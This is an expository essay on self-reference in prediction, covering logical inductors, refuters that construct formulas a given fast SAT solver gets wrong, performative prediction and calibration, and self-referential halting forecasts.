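Self-reference is harmless when a high price doesn't make a sentence false and a low price doesn't make it true. Suppose each day's sentence states that another sentence's price that day is between 60 and 70 cents. A logical inductor learns to price the first sentence near $1 when it is clearly true and near $0 when it is clearly false. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor learns to trust its later prices. Roughly, if a sentence's price today is conditional on its price next month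 being at least 70 cents, then today's conditional price is also at least 70 cents. Paradoxical sentences have to be an exception. Suppose a sentence states that its own price next month will be below 50 cents. The sentence is false if that price is 50 cents or more, so a logical inductor learns to set its price conditional on that outcome near $0.

### Asking a SAT solver for its own mistakes

A 3-SAT formula can describe a solver's run. Dan Gutfreund, Ronen Shaltiel and Amnon Ta-Shma used this to prove, in a paper published in final form in 2007, that if P ≠ NP, there is a fast way to find formulas that a given fast solver gets wrong. P ≠ NP is the widely believed but unproved claim that no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance of problems such as 3-SAT.

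Let A be a polynomial-time algorithm that is supposed to decide satisfiability. If A classifies a formula as satisfiable, we can use A to search for a satisfying assignment. We set x₁ to true and run A on the remaining formula. If A classifies that as unsatisfiable, we set x₁ to false and run A again. We then continue with x₂. This *search procedure* either ends with an assignment that we can check or exposes a mistake. A satisfiable formula is *missed* if the procedure fails to find a satisfying assignment for it.

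If P ≠ NP, the search procedure misses formulas at infinitely many sizes. Otherwise, we could add the finitely many missed formulas to its code and have a fast method for every formula. The claim "some formula of size n is missed" has a short certificate, namely the formula and an assignment that satisfies it, because we can quickly run the search procedure to confirm that it fails on the formula. Since 3-SAT is NP-complete, we can translate the claim into a formula M(n) that is satisfiable exactly when the claim is true.

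We run the search procedure on M(n). If it finds a satisfying assignment, that assignment encodes a missed formula of size n. If it doesn't, but the claim is true, then M(n) is satisfiable and is itself a missed formula. In both cases we can look through A's answers for the mistake. Either A classified the missed formula as unsatisfiable, or it classified some formula as satisfiable but as unsatisfiable under both values of the next variable, or it accepted a complete assignment that doesn't satisfy the formula. This leaves at most three formulas, and A is wrong about at least one of them.

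*Constructive Separations and Their Consequences* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) states the result in terms of a *refuter*, a polynomial-time algorithm that takes a size n and prints one input of that size. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability has a refuter that, at infinitely many sizes, prints a formula the algorithm gets wrong. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma proved similar results for randomized algorithms, assuming that no fast algorithm of the relevant kind solves every problem in NP.

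NeuroSAT with a fixed number of rounds runs in polynomial time, so the theorem covers it. If P ≠ NP, there is a fast way to produce formulas that it gets wrong, however accurate it is on random ones. Adding these formulas to a list of corrections wouldn't help for long, because the corrected solver is another fast algorithm with its own refuter.

The theorem is less useful against a particular solver at a particular size, because it doesn't identify the sizes at which the refuter succeeds. M(n) may also be unsatisfiable because A misses no formula of size n, and we can't always tell whether it is. The formulas can be enormous too. If A takes n² steps on a formula of size n, M(n) has to describe a run of that length, so running A on M(n) takes at least about n⁴ steps, or a trillion for n = 1,000. It takes much less computation to make NeuroSAT err with Geisler and colleagues' small edits.

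Chen and colleagues show that, under plausible conjectures, some hard problems in NP have no refuters. No polynomial-time algorithm solves these problems, but no fast method produces the inputs on which such algorithms fail.

Each refuter also targets only one solver. A distribution of formulas that is hard for all fast solvers would be a stronger result, but according to the survey *Average-Case Complexity*, nobody has derived such a distribution from P ≠ NP, even for other problems in NP. As far as anyone has proved, P ≠ NP could be true even if every distribution that a fast sampler can produce is easy on average for some fast solver. A solver could therefore succeed on random instances and still fail on instances built from its own code.

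*Report on Generic Case Complexity* (2007) describes Nancy Lynch's theorem that any decision problem without a polynomial-time algorithm has a fixed, computable set of inputs on which every fast algorithm succeeds only finitely often. A computable set can still be slow to compute, so the theorem doesn't give an adversary a fast way to find the set's members.

### Forecasts that change people's behaviour

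Many forecasts about people affect what they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on such forecasts, gives the example of a model that predicts a child's success at school partly from the number of books at home. Parents who learn this can buy more books. In the survey's terms, using the model changes the distribution of cases. A calibration test run before anyone used the model therefore measured a different distribution.

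Economists discussed the problem long before computers made such predictions. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, recounts that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it false. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to show that correct public forecasts can still exist. Suppose a public forecast of p makes an event happen with probability 0.8 − 0.6p. A forecast of 0.8 would be wrong, because the event would then happen with probability 0.32, but a forecast of 0.5 would be correct.

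This argument works only if the probability of the event changes continuously with the forecast. A mathematical sentence is either true or false, so if its truth value depends on the forecast, it must jump from one to the other at some point. A single sentence like "G halts" may have no correct forecast. A forecaster can only balance the errors over many such sentences.

Perdomo proves that a forecaster can find such balanced predictions efficiently, without assuming that people respond smoothly to forecasts. He converts an algorithm that makes forecasts one at a time into a single randomised predictor that is approximately multicalibrated on the outcomes it helps to cause. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of cases observed. The guarantee can't cover every collection of tests, because the outcome may depend on the forecast announced after randomising.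 Under Dawid's rule, no predictor could pass a pair of tests that sharply separate forecasts below 1/2 from the rest, although one could pass smoother tests.

Calibration can also reward a forecaster for making events harder to predict. Suppose that forecasting a failure probability of 0 keeps a bank's customers calm and the bank survives, while forecasting 1/2 makes them so nervous that half of all banks fail at random. A forecaster who always announces 1/2 is calibrated, and no other forecast would score better on the resulting outcomes. But a forecaster who always announces 0 is also calibrated, has a Brier score of 0 instead of 1/4, and causes no failures. Perdomo proves that a predictor can be multicalibrated for every bounded test and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

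A mathematical equivalent is a program that halts if H assigns a probability of at least 1/2 to its halting, and loops forever otherwise. Answers of 0 and 1 are both perfectly accurate. Neither calibration nor any amount of mathematical knowledge gives H a reason to prefer one, because whether the program halts depends on H's own answer.

A conditional forecast may be correct even when no unconditional forecast can be. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) considers a government that introduces social distancing exactly when the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above 1/2. If distancing always prevents an outbreak and doing nothing always leads to one, every unconditional forecast is wrong. But the forecaster can correctly say that there will be few cases with distancing and many without it.

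A predictor could similarly report, correctly, that G runs forever if H's answer is at least 1/2 and halts if it is lower. A user who then looked up H's answer would know whether G halts. H cannot give this conditional answer because it has to return a single number.
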